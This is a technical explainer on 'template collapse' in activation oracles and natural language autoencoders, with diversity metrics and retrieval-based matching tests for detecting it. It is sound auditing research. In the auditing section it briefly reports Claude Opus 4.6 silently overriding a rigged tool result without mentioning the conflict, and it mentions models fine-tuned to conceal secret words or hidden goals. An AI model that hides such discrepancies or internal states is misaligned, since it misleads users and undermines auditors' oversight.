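# Template collapse in verbalized explanations of model internals

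## Explainer models and the meaning of template collapse

An explainer model is a language model trained to describe, in ordinary words, what another language model is computing. Template collapse is a failure in which the explainer's descriptions are fluent, and often varied in wording, but depend very little on which internal state it received. For example, "The text is building towards an important word" would fit almost any half-finished sentence, even though it appears to describe a specific moment in a model's processing. The term comes from April 2026 work on reinforcement-learning agents. Nobody seems to have measured the failure under that name in explainers, so what the term should mean for them depends on how explainers work.

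A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of thousands of numbers called an activation, or h. The activation represents what the model has extracted from the text so far and will use to predict the next words, such as the language, the topic, and sometimes a guess about the person asking. People can't interpret the raw numbers directly, and older tools interpret them only one piece at a time. A linear probe is a small classifier that tests an activation for one property the researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits the activation into a few entries from a learned dictionary, which someone then has to label. An explainer takes h from the model being studied, called the target model, and writes an explanation, z, that anyone can read.

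### Activation oracles

The two main kinds of explainer differ in their training signal. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, and it learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives no questions or reference answers. It learns from how well a second model can reconstruct the activation from its text.

The oracle line of work starts with LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. To get questions with known answers, they begin a conversation with a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. The target model processes the conversation, and the researchers save its activations. They then train the explainer to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations, without seeing the conversation.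 As Anthropic notes in its summary of the later oracle work, a model that can see the system prompt writes the correct answers used in training.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, turned this into a general-purpose tool. Their prompt to the oracle contains the number of the layer the activation came from, a placeholder token for each activation (they use a plain question mark), and a question. At an early layer the oracle holds its own vector p at the placeholder's position, and the researchers add the target's activation to it:

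p′ = p + ‖p‖ · h / ‖h‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula rescales h to the length of p before adding it, so activations from different layers have comparable lengths and only the direction of h affects the result. The oracle then generates its answer token by token, like any language model.

The activation is therefore a small part of the oracle's input. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that a stronger injection raised the oracle's score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. They guess that language models strongly tend to spread weight fairly evenly over tokens and seldom base a whole answer on a single one.

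Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to make each token of the right output more probable given the input. They used about a million examples. Some came from the LatentQA data, and some from seven existing classification datasets, which they recast as yes/no questions ("Is this statement true?"). In the rest, the oracle had to predict between one and twenty tokens just before or after the activation, a task that needs no labels and works on any text.

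The results gave people a reason to take oracles seriously. In one test, the target model was fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though the word did not appear in the prompt. But an oracle is itself a capable language model, and Anthropic warns that it may reach a conclusion the target never reached or make a plausible guess. Nearly every question has a plausible default answer, which an oracle can give without reading the activation.

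### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into an intermediate code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Anthropic in which the code is English text. One language model, the verbalizer, maps an activation from the target model to an explanation. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. Both start as copies of the target model.

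The verbalizer is given a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains one special token, and the researchers replace its embedding (the vector that normally represents a word at the model's input) with a rescaled copy of h. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets totaling under 500 tokens. It samples words from its own probabilities, so two runs on the same activation give different texts. The reconstructor is the target model cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into an estimate, AR(z).

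Training tries to make the estimate land close to the original. The loss is the average squared distance, taken over activations from a large body of text and over the explanations the verbalizer samples for them:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers usually report a rescaled version, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the mean activation:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

If always guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.8, and reconstructing the activation from the text gives 0.24, then FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. A verbalizer that wrote the same text for every activation could not score above 0, because the reconstructor would have to return the same vector each time, and the best such vector is the mean. A positive FVE therefore shows that some information about h passes through the text, but not that a reader could find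 it there. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the more general criticism that FVE compares vectors without checking any of the text's claims.

Training begins with a warm start because plain copies of the target model do badly. The verbalizer has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut text snippets at random points, saved the activation at each cut, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of the text up to that point. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce the analysis from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the analysis. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. It also sets the format of the explanations, short paragraphs with topic headings, which persists through the rest of training.

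Joint training then brings FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. At each step, the verbalizer samples explanations for a batch of activations, and the reconstructor estimates the activations from those explanations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression towards the true activations. The error can't be backpropagated through sampled words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. The reward is the negative of the squared reconstruction error.

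For their open-model versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each sample's reward with those of other samples for the same input. Suppose four explanations of one activation earn rewards of −0.30, −0.25, −0.40 and −0.25. The average is −0.30, so training makes the second and fourth explanations more probable, makes the third less probable, and leaves the first roughly unchanged. Chalnev (2026), who independently developed a similar pair of models in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, also used groups of four.

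The reward doesn't require readable English. Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without the warm start drifted into garbled text while FVE went up. The other safeguard is a KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the reward to discourage the verbalizer from straying from the word choices of a fixed reference model. According to Šekrst and Geld, the reference for the Anthropic NLAs is the verbalizer after the warm start. Chalnev used the unmodified base model. The choice matters for stock phrases because a penalty anchored to the warm-started verbalizer keeps the explainer close to the habits, good and bad, that it learned from the teacher's summaries.

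### The term and its four regimes

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) coined "template collapse" in *RAGEN-2* to describe a different problem. They used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents that write out some reasoning before they act, on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, arithmetic games and web shopping. People who run such training often track the entropy of the reasoning, meaning how varied it is, and take steady entropy as a sign that training is going well. Wang and colleagues found runs with steady entropy in which the reasoning no longer depended on the specific problem the agent was given.

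Their diagnosis rests on a standard identity. Let X be the input and Z the reasoning text. Then

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the text. H(Z|X) is the variety that remains once the input is fixed, which is what you see when you sample several times from one prompt. I(X;Z) is the mutual information, or how much the text narrows down which input produced it. For example, an agent might have four stock paragraphs and four equally likely inputs. If it picks a paragraph at random each time, H(Z) is 2 bits, all of it H(Z|X), and the mutual information is zero. If each paragraph is instead tied to a different input, H(Z) is still 2 bits, but all of it is mutual information. Both cases produce four distinct paragraphs, so counting them would not reveal the difference.

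*RAGEN-2* crosses the two terms to get four regimes. The last column below replaces X with an activation and Z with an explanation.

| Regime | Variety for one input | Dependence on the input | The same pattern in an explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | High | High | Several wordings per activation, all pointing to that activation |
| Template collapse | High | Low | Several wordings per activation, all of which would suit other activations |
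| Compressed reasoning | Low | High | One fixed wording per activation, different for each |
| Low-entropy collapse | Low | Low | Nearly the same text for every activation |

That column is an inference. The identity H(z) = I(h;z) + H(z|h) carries over because it holds for any two random variables, but the empirical findings of *RAGEN-2* may not. In its experiments, mutual information fell early in training, before task success did, while the variety within each input stayed high. However, an agent's reward depends on its actions, and an agent can sometimes succeed with reasoning that ignores the input. An NLA's reward depends directly on the explanation, and an explanation that ignores h should lead to a poor reconstruction, which is a fair reason to expect less collapse in NLAs. Standard activation oracles do not use reinforcement learning, so any collapse there must have another cause.

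The regimes also rank a little differently for explainers. Wang and colleagues treat diverse reasoning as the goal, which makes sense for an agent that has to explore. For an explainer, the compressed regime looks at least as good, because a reader gains nothing from five different descriptions of the same activation. The regime called template collapse and the low-entropy regime are about equally harmful to an auditor, so it seems sensible to use "template collapse" for both in explainers. The term then covers explanations that may vary in wording but depend little on which activation the explainer received. This dependence is a matter of degree, and an explainer can be collapsed among similar activations but still distinguish medicine from computer code.

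### Neighbouring failures

Several other faults look like template collapse on a quick reading, and an invented example helps to keep them apart. Take four activations, each from the last token of a short text:

- A: "The surgeon washed her hands and reached for the"
- B: "The nurse checked the chart and reached for the"
- C: "def double(x): return x +"
- D: "Dear tenant, your rent is now two weeks"

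The explanations in the table are invented as well.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Surgeon about to pick up an operating tool | Nurse with a chart, about to pick up something on the ward | Python function that doubles x; x comes next | Landlord's letter; a word for "overdue" comes next |
| Format template | Genre: hospital story. Next: surgical tool | Genre: hospital story. Next: ward equipment | Genre: code. Next: x | Genre: formal letter. Next: "late" |
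| Template collapse | A passage building towards an important noun | Mid-sentence, with the key word still to come | An unfinished phrase that needs its main term | The central word is about to appear |
| Confabulation | Dr Patel, a surgeon, reaching for a bone saw | Night nurse in Leeds reaching for a syringe | Python function that triples x | Bank's letter about a missed mortgage payment |
| Text inversion | "washed her hands and reached for the" | "checked the chart and reached for the" | "return x +" | "your rent is now two weeks" |
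| Mode collapse | A sentence that will continue | A sentence that will continue | A sentence that will continue | A sentence that will continue |

Each statement in the third row is true, or true enough, of all four texts, so if the statements were shuffled, no reader could match them to their texts again. These statements are content templates, stock claims that an explainer reuses for many different activations. Template collapse occurs when content templates make up most of the explainer's output.

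A format template is a fixed layout or opening phrase. Its slots may still hold something particular, as they do in the second row, and the warm start of an NLA introduces such a template on purpose. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, a small hobby reproduction by the pseudonymous developer AlexWortega, provides an example. In one training run, the explanations for twenty prompts about Chinese politics all open with the words "Syntactic feature: The last token". They then correctly name the last word of the prompt, such as "government" or "because". Twelve of the twenty go on to claim that the token requires a direct object. Many of the prompts end on a preposition or a verb, so the repetition is partly justified, but the example shows how a stock claim can follow an informative slot. *RAGEN-2* reports runs with near-perfect formatting and low mutual information, so a tidy layout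 is not evidence for or against template collapse.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) report a plainer content template in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*. They asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems from the target model's activations, and "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. The right number may have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, but they did not check this.

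A confabulation is a claim that the source text contradicts or does not support. The confabulated row in the table is full of errors, yet anyone could match each entry to its text. Real confabulations are often similar. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an Anthropic NLA named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Chalnev's explainer turned Alice giving apples to Bob into Sarah giving away marbles. Such explanations can carry a good deal of information about h while misleading a reader on the details. As Šekrst and Geld point out, a sentence can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Collapsed explanations tend to contain few errors but little information about h, since a vague enough statement is hard to get wrong. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each problem for a single text, a report of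 the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards. "An award ceremony was held" is too generic to be much use, and a fluent sentence with the wrong host is a fabrication.

In text inversion, the explainer recovers the words near the activation without reading anything deeper about the target's state. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note that an oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby tokens, so it should be good at this. Inverted explanations distinguish A, B, C and D perfectly. They don't distinguish two activations that share the same nearby words but come from different internal states, so an explainer that relies on inversion would look collapsed in those cases. NLAs seem to go beyond inversion at least sometimes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to models fine-tuned to conceal the word moon, ship or snow. Explanations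 stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the three versions of each base model had read the same prompt.

Ordinary mode collapse is a loss of variety, in which repeated sampling returns the same few outputs. The bottom row of the table shows the bad case, where the explainer gives one sentence for every input. But if the explainer always uses one wording for A and a different one for B, the reader loses no information. In *RAGEN-2*, the usual remedies for mode collapse, such as tuning the KL penalty or adding an entropy bonus, mostly changed the variety within each input. They would make the third row of the table wordier but no more specific.

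The near neighbours A and B illustrate partial collapse. An explainer that wrote only "hospital story", "code" or "formal letter" would supply 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of the four activations. It would seem to work well on a varied sample, but it would not show how the model's state differs between the surgeon and the nurse.

### What an auditor loses

Auditors use explainers to look for things a model does not state openly, such as a hidden goal, a suspicion that it is being tested, or a false belief about the user. A claim in an explanation is evidence for such a state only to the extent that the explainer produces it more often when the state is present than when it is absent. If explanations are interchangeable, the two rates are equal and the claim provides no evidence about the state.

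The Anthropic case studies depend on explanations that differ between transcripts. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and NLA explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked five transcripts, each with a different language, and found that the explanations consistently named the right language, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This led them to faulty training data. If the explanations for all five had repeated "The user may not be a native English speaker", they would have been accurate but would not have identified the language. Their measure of whether Opus 4.6 suspects a test also depends on such differences. It flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts, which they took as a rough noise floor, and more than 5%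 on 10 of 16 evaluations. A stock remark about artificial-looking prompts would have raised both figures.

Collapse also makes repetition a poor sign that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens, and in their data true claims did recur more often than false ones. But a content template recurs everywhere, so in a collapsed explainer the same rule would favour the least informative claims. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator will read the absence of an incriminating explanation as exoneration. Collapse makes that inference unsafe, because an explainer stuck on stock phrases would give no incriminating explanation for any model.

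Some conclusions depend on how explanations differ from one token to the next. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return a wrong result, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer but not at earlier tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. If the explanations had made the same remark about deception at every token, the researchers could not have chosen between those two readings.

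## Finding repeated templates in a sample of explanations

The simplest way to look for template collapse is to collect a sample of explanations and see what repeats. This requires only the explainer and some text, and it can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test for. It's only a first check, because explanations can be informative despite repetition or uninformative despite varied wording.

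### Drawing the sample

A narrow sample makes any explainer look repetitive, since accurate descriptions of fifty recipes would be similar. The texts should therefore cover many topics and formats, including stories, code, chat and forms. The sample should also include different types of token, because a word such as "rhythmic" reveals a good deal about what the model is processing, while a space or a full stop could come from almost any text. A sample of only whole words could miss stock explanations at spaces and punctuation marks.

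The choice of positions and layers also affects what a sample shows. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) applied NLAs to models fine-tuned to keep a secret word. The explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, so a sample without those positions would make the explainer seem less informative than it is. The baseline NLA was trained on activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six of the secret words it was more reliable on activations from an early layer.

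An oracle's answers also depend on the question. In a test from *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), an oracle had to predict whether the target model would say "walk" or "drive". On the same activations, "What answer is this model going to give?" produced 2 correct answers out of 16, "What is the model recommending?" produced 7, and a question that named both options produced 11. The number of activations matters too. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle about a reasoning model that was about to change course, the oracle's answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last activation, and 2.10 when it was given the last fifty. Someone who tried only one question on one activation could easily mistake a badly posed question for a collapsed explainer.

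The next step is to draw several explanations for each activation, at the temperature people will use in practice. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample their NLAs at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Five explanations for each of 200 activations would be a reasonable start. If a phrase turns up for 10% of the activations, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. Explanations of the same activation aren't independent, so error bars should come from resampling whole activations. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compares chatbot replies on 25 text metrics, uses 10,000 resamples of the prompts for the same purpose.

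If the explainer is still in training, it helps to repeat the check at several checkpoints. Bazzani and Mossing first tried rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones throughout training, and found that the explanations gradually became "vague and hedgy".

### Reading and counting

You can find out what to count by reading some explanations first. Bauer and colleagues recommend doing this for every new oracle checkpoint, even when a benchmark is available. It helps to read a batch before seeing the source texts and mark every sentence that you could move to another explanation without anyone noticing.

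An independent user generated 40,000 explanations with the NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. Half were for random tokens in pretraining-style documents and half for random tokens in chats. Almost all of the explanations the user read had the same three parts, each a sentence or two long. The first part names the kind of document and then, after a colon, its subject. The second quotes some nearby words and explains them. The third describes the current token and what has to follow it. 80% of the explanations for chat text also began with the word "Structured", compared with 7% for other text.

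The three-part layout is only a format template, but you can calculate how much the opening word reveals. The sample is half chat and half other text, so telling the two apart takes 1 bit of information. Knowing whether an explanation opens with "Structured" provides about 0.44 bits of that. Within the chat half, it provides at most 0.72 bits about which activation the explainer received, while picking out one activation from 20,000 takes 14.3 bits. Nearly everything that could identify a particular chat activation must therefore come from the rest of the explanation.

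Counting identical openings misses templates whose details change. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for both in self-introductions that language models wrote in the roles of 1,144 invented people. They first calculated the fraction of unique first sentences in 500 introductions per model. They then replaced names and digits with placeholders and calculated the share of introductions with the most common "skeleton". For CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, 73.5% of openings were unique, but 20.5% of introductions shared a single skeleton.

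Finding templates in explanations requires one more placeholder, for quoted text. For example, the invented sentences 'Final token "because" ends a clause' and 'Final token "rhythm" ends a clause' share the frame 'Final token QUOTE ends a clause'. It's worth applying the placeholders to every sentence, since a stock claim may come at the end of an explanation. For each common frame, it's also worth recording how many activations and topics it covers and what the placeholders replaced. A frame that stays constant while the replaced words change with the activation is a format template. A whole claim that recurs across unrelated activations, with nothing to replace, is a candidate content template.

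Some templates span a whole text. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) finds them by labelling each part of a reply by its function, such as paraphrase, validation or advice, and writing patterns over the labels. A good pattern matches many replies and covers most of each one. The researchers refined their patterns on replies from one study and tested them on a second, because patterns written to fit one sample may not describe another. The same precaution applies to explanations, where an analyst can find the frames on half of the activations and report the counts from the other half.

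### Diversity metrics

Counts of frames depend on which frames the reader noticed. Diversity metrics summarize the whole sample in a few numbers, which is useful for comparing checkpoints.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in the pooled explanations, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Lower values mean more repetition. For example, the invented explanations "the next word is a noun" and "the next word is a verb" together contain ten two-word sequences, six of them different, so their distinct-2 is 0.6. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) describes such measures as a generalization of the type-token ratio, which linguists use to measure vocabulary richness. Distinct-n misses paraphrase. "The key word is still to come" and "This sentence needs its main noun" share no two-word sequence, so their distinct-2 is 1, the maximum, although they make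 nearly the same empty claim.

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. You score each explanation against all the others and average the results, so a higher value means more repetition. Self-BLEU also misses paraphrase, and it seems to respond mainly to heavy copying. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports it for news articles and for human and model summaries of them. Two models scored 0.036 and 0.047, while every other source scored between 0 and 0.003. For explainers, it makes sense to calculate self-BLEU separately for explanations of the same activation and explanations of different ones, because explanations of the same activation ought to be similar.

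The compression ratio is the size of the pooled text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, which replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies. More repetition gives a higher ratio. On the news data, the ratio correlated strongly with most other word-sequence scores and was much faster to calculate. Some papers report the inverse. *SPA* (2026), which is about adding knowledge to language models, treats lower values as more repetitive. The order of the sample also affects the result, because gzip only finds repeats within about the last 32,000 characters, or perhaps fifteen long NLA explanations. Shuffling the explanations first, or using a compressor that searches further back, can reduce this effect.

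Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) look for repeated grammatical patterns in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. They replace each word with its part-of-speech tag and search for sequences of four to eight tags that recur across the sample, keeping the 100 most frequent as templates. The template rate is the fraction of texts that contain at least one template. Templates-per-token is the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words.

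When Shaib and colleagues had OLMo-7B summarize film reviews, about 97% of the summaries contained a six-tag template at every sampling temperature they tried. The template rate therefore has little room to rise when the writing is already formulaic, as NLA explanations are, and templates-per-token is likely to be more useful. The method also doesn't measure repeated content. The same tag sequence matches "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which have little in common besides grammar. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the method to repetition within a single text, which would help with an explainer that uses one frame for every paragraph.

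Embeddings can catch some of the paraphrases that word counts miss. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. You can then group the vectors into clusters and see whether a few clusters hold most of the explanations. The Vendi score avoids having to choose clusters. Put the similarity of every pair of explanations into an n × n table, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated, and divide every entry by n. The table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ then add up to 1, and

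Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all n explanations are identical, to n, when they are all completely dissimilar, so it works as an effective number of different explanations. *The Vendi Score* (2022) proves that if the distinct texts in a sample are completely dissimilar, the score depends only on how often each one occurs.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences whose relative diversity they controlled. The most common measure, the mean distance between pairs, did worse than several alternatives. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true diversity ranking, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. Results depended on the embedding model, and one built to capture writing style couldn't detect differences in meaning. Su and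 colleagues tested only single sentences, so embedding an explanation sentence by sentence is safer than embedding it whole.

Embeddings also respond strongly to topic. If an explainer writes "A medical text building towards an important word" and "A legal text building towards an important word", the two will probably fall into different clusters, even though they use the same template and differ only in topic. Conversely, a shared layout can make specific explanations look alike. Removing fixed headings before embedding helps prevent this.

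Length distorts many of these metrics. Longer texts reuse more words, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that all the scores based on the type-token ratio correlated highly with length. Researchers usually control for this by cutting every text to the same length. *SPA*, for example, drops texts under 100 words and cuts the rest to 100. If an explainer always describes the document before the current token, this would cut off the part about the token. Comparing the same part of each explanation, such as the final paragraph, avoids this problem.

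A few metrics are enough. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends text length, the compression ratio for words and for parts of speech, self-BLEU, and self-repetition. Self-repetition takes each four-word sequence in a text and counts the other texts that contain it, so it directly measures stock phrases. None of these metrics has a natural threshold, so it's best to compare them with the same metrics on human- or teacher-written descriptions of the same texts.

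### Asking a judge for the rate of vague answers

A judge model can recognize an empty claim in any wording. You show it each answer, preferably with the source text, and ask whether the answer is generic. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) applied this method to the released Qwen3 oracles. It probed 77 points in 33 rollouts (stretches of a model's written reasoning) on geometry, combinatorics, physics, logic and number theory, with questions such as whether the model was uncertain about something. Claude Opus, as judge, classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic.

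In one published example, the target model had just finished an arithmetic problem and was about to check it. The oracle answered that the model was uncertain about "the accuracy of its initial calculation", which was roughly right but would also be roughly right for most arithmetic problems. On a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, the oracle said the model was unsure "whether the logical deductions are consistent with the given conditions", which would suit almost any logic puzzle.

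With 33 rollouts, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Template collapse is also an inference from the result, which shows only that answers were vague. A judge who sees one answer at a time can't tell whether the oracle gives the same answer for every activation. Some stock answers are concrete, like the "10" that the same oracle kept predicting for unrelated sums, and a judge checking for vagueness might well miss them. A vague answer could also be the best available if the activation held little information.

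The judge needs checking too. Bauer and colleagues warn that judging vagueness reliably takes careful prompt design and manual spot checks. They score the opposite quality, which is how concrete, problem-specific and falsifiable an answer is. Their improved training raised an oracle's score from 0.076 to 0.205, on a scale adjusted so that 0 is chance. A lower vagueness rate isn't always an improvement, because the oracles "confidently hallucinate when pushed to be specific", according to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the Qwen3 study.

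### Why diversity is not enough

All the diversity metrics have the same limitation as the count of four stock paragraphs in the previous section. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of eight kinds of activation, from recipes, contracts, football reports, Python code, love letters, hospital stories, physics lectures and election news. Two explainers share a stock of eight sentences, one for each kind, such as "This is a recipe". The random explainer picks a sentence at random, while the matched explainer always picks the one that fits. Over a large sample, both use each sentence about one time in eight.

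| | Random explainer | Matched explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the explanations | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Entropy left once the activation is known | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Information about the activation | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Vendi score, if the sentences count as unrelated | 8 | 8 |
| Distinct-n, self-BLEU, template rate | Same | Same |

Eight equally common sentences have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The identity behind the four regimes gives the information about the activation as the first row minus the second. The diversity scores are the same for both pools because they are computed only from the pooled text, and the two pools contain the same sentences in the same proportions. The compression ratio is also the same when both pools are in the same order.

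Checking the sentences against the source texts would expose the random explainer in this example, because seven in eight would be wrong. The check would not expose it if all eight sentences were vague enough to fit any of the texts.

Xiao and colleagues' self-introductions show a similar contrast, although their inputs were invented people and not activations. Each model wrote three introductions per person, which let the researchers separate variation between people from variation between samples for the same person. They measured seven features of the writing, including length, hedging and emotional words. MiniMax-M2-Her had the most varied openings of the eight models, with 96.3% unique, but differences between people accounted for only 17% of its variation, the lowest share. Qwen3-4B had the least varied openings, with 57.4% unique, and the highest share, at 51%.

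Wang and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in their agents, where entropy measures had a slight negative correlation with final task performance (−0.11 to −0.14).

A rigid format can also hold specific content. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The NLA explanation at the line break follows the usual layout of five short paragraphs, most of which open by naming a type of text, and the last of which is about the final token. A count of frames would flag it as repetitive. Yet all five paragraphs mention a rabbit, and the model went on to end the couplet with "rabbit", a word that hadn't yet appeared. The researchers then changed only the words connected with the rhyme, for example "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", and kept the layout. They ran both versions through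 the reconstructor and pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference between the two outputs. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

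## Testing whether an explanation identifies its own activation

Unlike phrase counts and diversity scores, a matching test takes into account which activation each explanation came from. The test shuffles a batch of activations and their explanations, then measures how accurately they can be paired again. If the explanations have collapsed, accuracy will be close to chance, however varied their wording is.

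### Scoring every explanation against every activation

Wang and colleagues developed a matching test for their agents' reasoning, and it works for explainers if activations replace prompts. Take P activations and sample G explanations of each. Then, for every explanation and every activation in the batch, calculate how likely the explainer would have been to write that explanation if it had received that activation. This doesn't require generating anything new. You run the explainer on the activation together with the finished explanation, and add up the log-probabilities it assigns to the explanation's tokens. If zᵢₖ is the k-th explanation of activation hᵢ, the result is a table of log-likelihoods:

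L(i, k, j) = log p(zᵢₖ | hⱼ)

Retrieval accuracy is the fraction of explanations that score highest under their own activation. If the explanations don't depend on the activation, accuracy is 1/P for a batch of P activations, or 1.56% for a batch of 64. An explanation that scores the same under every activation should count as 1/P of a success, because software that breaks ties by taking the first entry can give misleading results. Wang and colleagues also use a looser version that counts a success when the right input is among the top two, four or eight.

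Retrieval accuracy doesn't show whether an explanation won narrowly or easily. The in-batch information estimate does. For each explanation, it compares the likelihood under the right activation with the average likelihood over the whole batch:

information = log p(zᵢₖ | hᵢ) − log( (1/P) Σⱼ p(zᵢₖ | hⱼ) )

You then average this over all the explanations. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The estimate is zero if the right activation makes the text no more likely than the batch does on average. It can't exceed log P, because the batch average includes the right activation and is therefore at least 1/P of the matched likelihood, even if the text is impossible under every other activation.

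In a hypothetical example with four activations, a generic explanation might be "A passage building towards an important noun", and a specific one might be "Surgeon about to pick up an operating tool".

| | Log-likelihood under its own activation | Under each of the other three | Log of the batch average | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | −20 | −20 | −20 | 0 nats |
| Specific text | −22 | −30 | −23.385 | 1.385 nats |

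The maximum for four activations is log 4 = 1.386 nats, so the specific text identifies its activation almost perfectly. But given the surgeon activation, the explainer is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to write the generic sentence as the specific one. Picking the most probable explanation would therefore select the generic sentence, which carries no information about which of the four activations it describes.

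If you sample the explanations from the explainer and compute the likelihoods at the same temperature, the average is an unbiased estimate of how much information an explanation gives about which of the P activations produced it. Over random batches, this average tends to understate I(h;z), the information an explanation gives about activations in general, because a few activations produce less variety than all activations together, so there is less to distinguish.

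Wang and colleagues usually divide the scores by the number of tokens, which helps when the length of the text changes during training but removes the fixed ceiling. If the specific text above had 11 tokens, it would score about 0.126 nats per token, and you couldn't tell from that number alone that it was nearly perfect. For explainers, the undivided score is easier to interpret. To monitor training, Wang and colleagues prefer to also divide by the spread of scores in the batch and smooth the result over time. This works for a trend line, but the result is no longer in nats.

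They validated these scores on agents by comparing runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and data filters. The best information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, whereas the entropy measures had slightly negative correlations. The +0.39 correlation is modest, and some individual runs didn't follow the trend. On box-pushing puzzles, one run with a retrieval accuracy of 0.91 had a peak success rate of only 16%, while another with an accuracy of 0.36 had a success rate of 45%. The test can show that text depends on its input, but the text may still be of little use. There seems to be no comparable validation for explainers, such as a study of whether auditors do better with explanations that score higher.

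### Choosing a scorer

The explainer's own likelihood is the most sensitive scorer, and it works for oracles as well as NLAs. Fixed headings and stock openings have roughly the same probability under every activation, so they cancel out when scores are compared across activations. But any wording that varies with the activation can raise the score, even a comma or synonym that no reader would notice. A low score is therefore good evidence of collapse, while a high score is weaker evidence that the explanations are informative to people. With an oracle, you have to ask the same question about every activation in the batch, or differences between the questions may reveal which answer belongs to which activation. The number of scores grows with the square of the number of activations, so five explanations for each of 64 activations require 64 × 64 × 5 = 20,480 scores.

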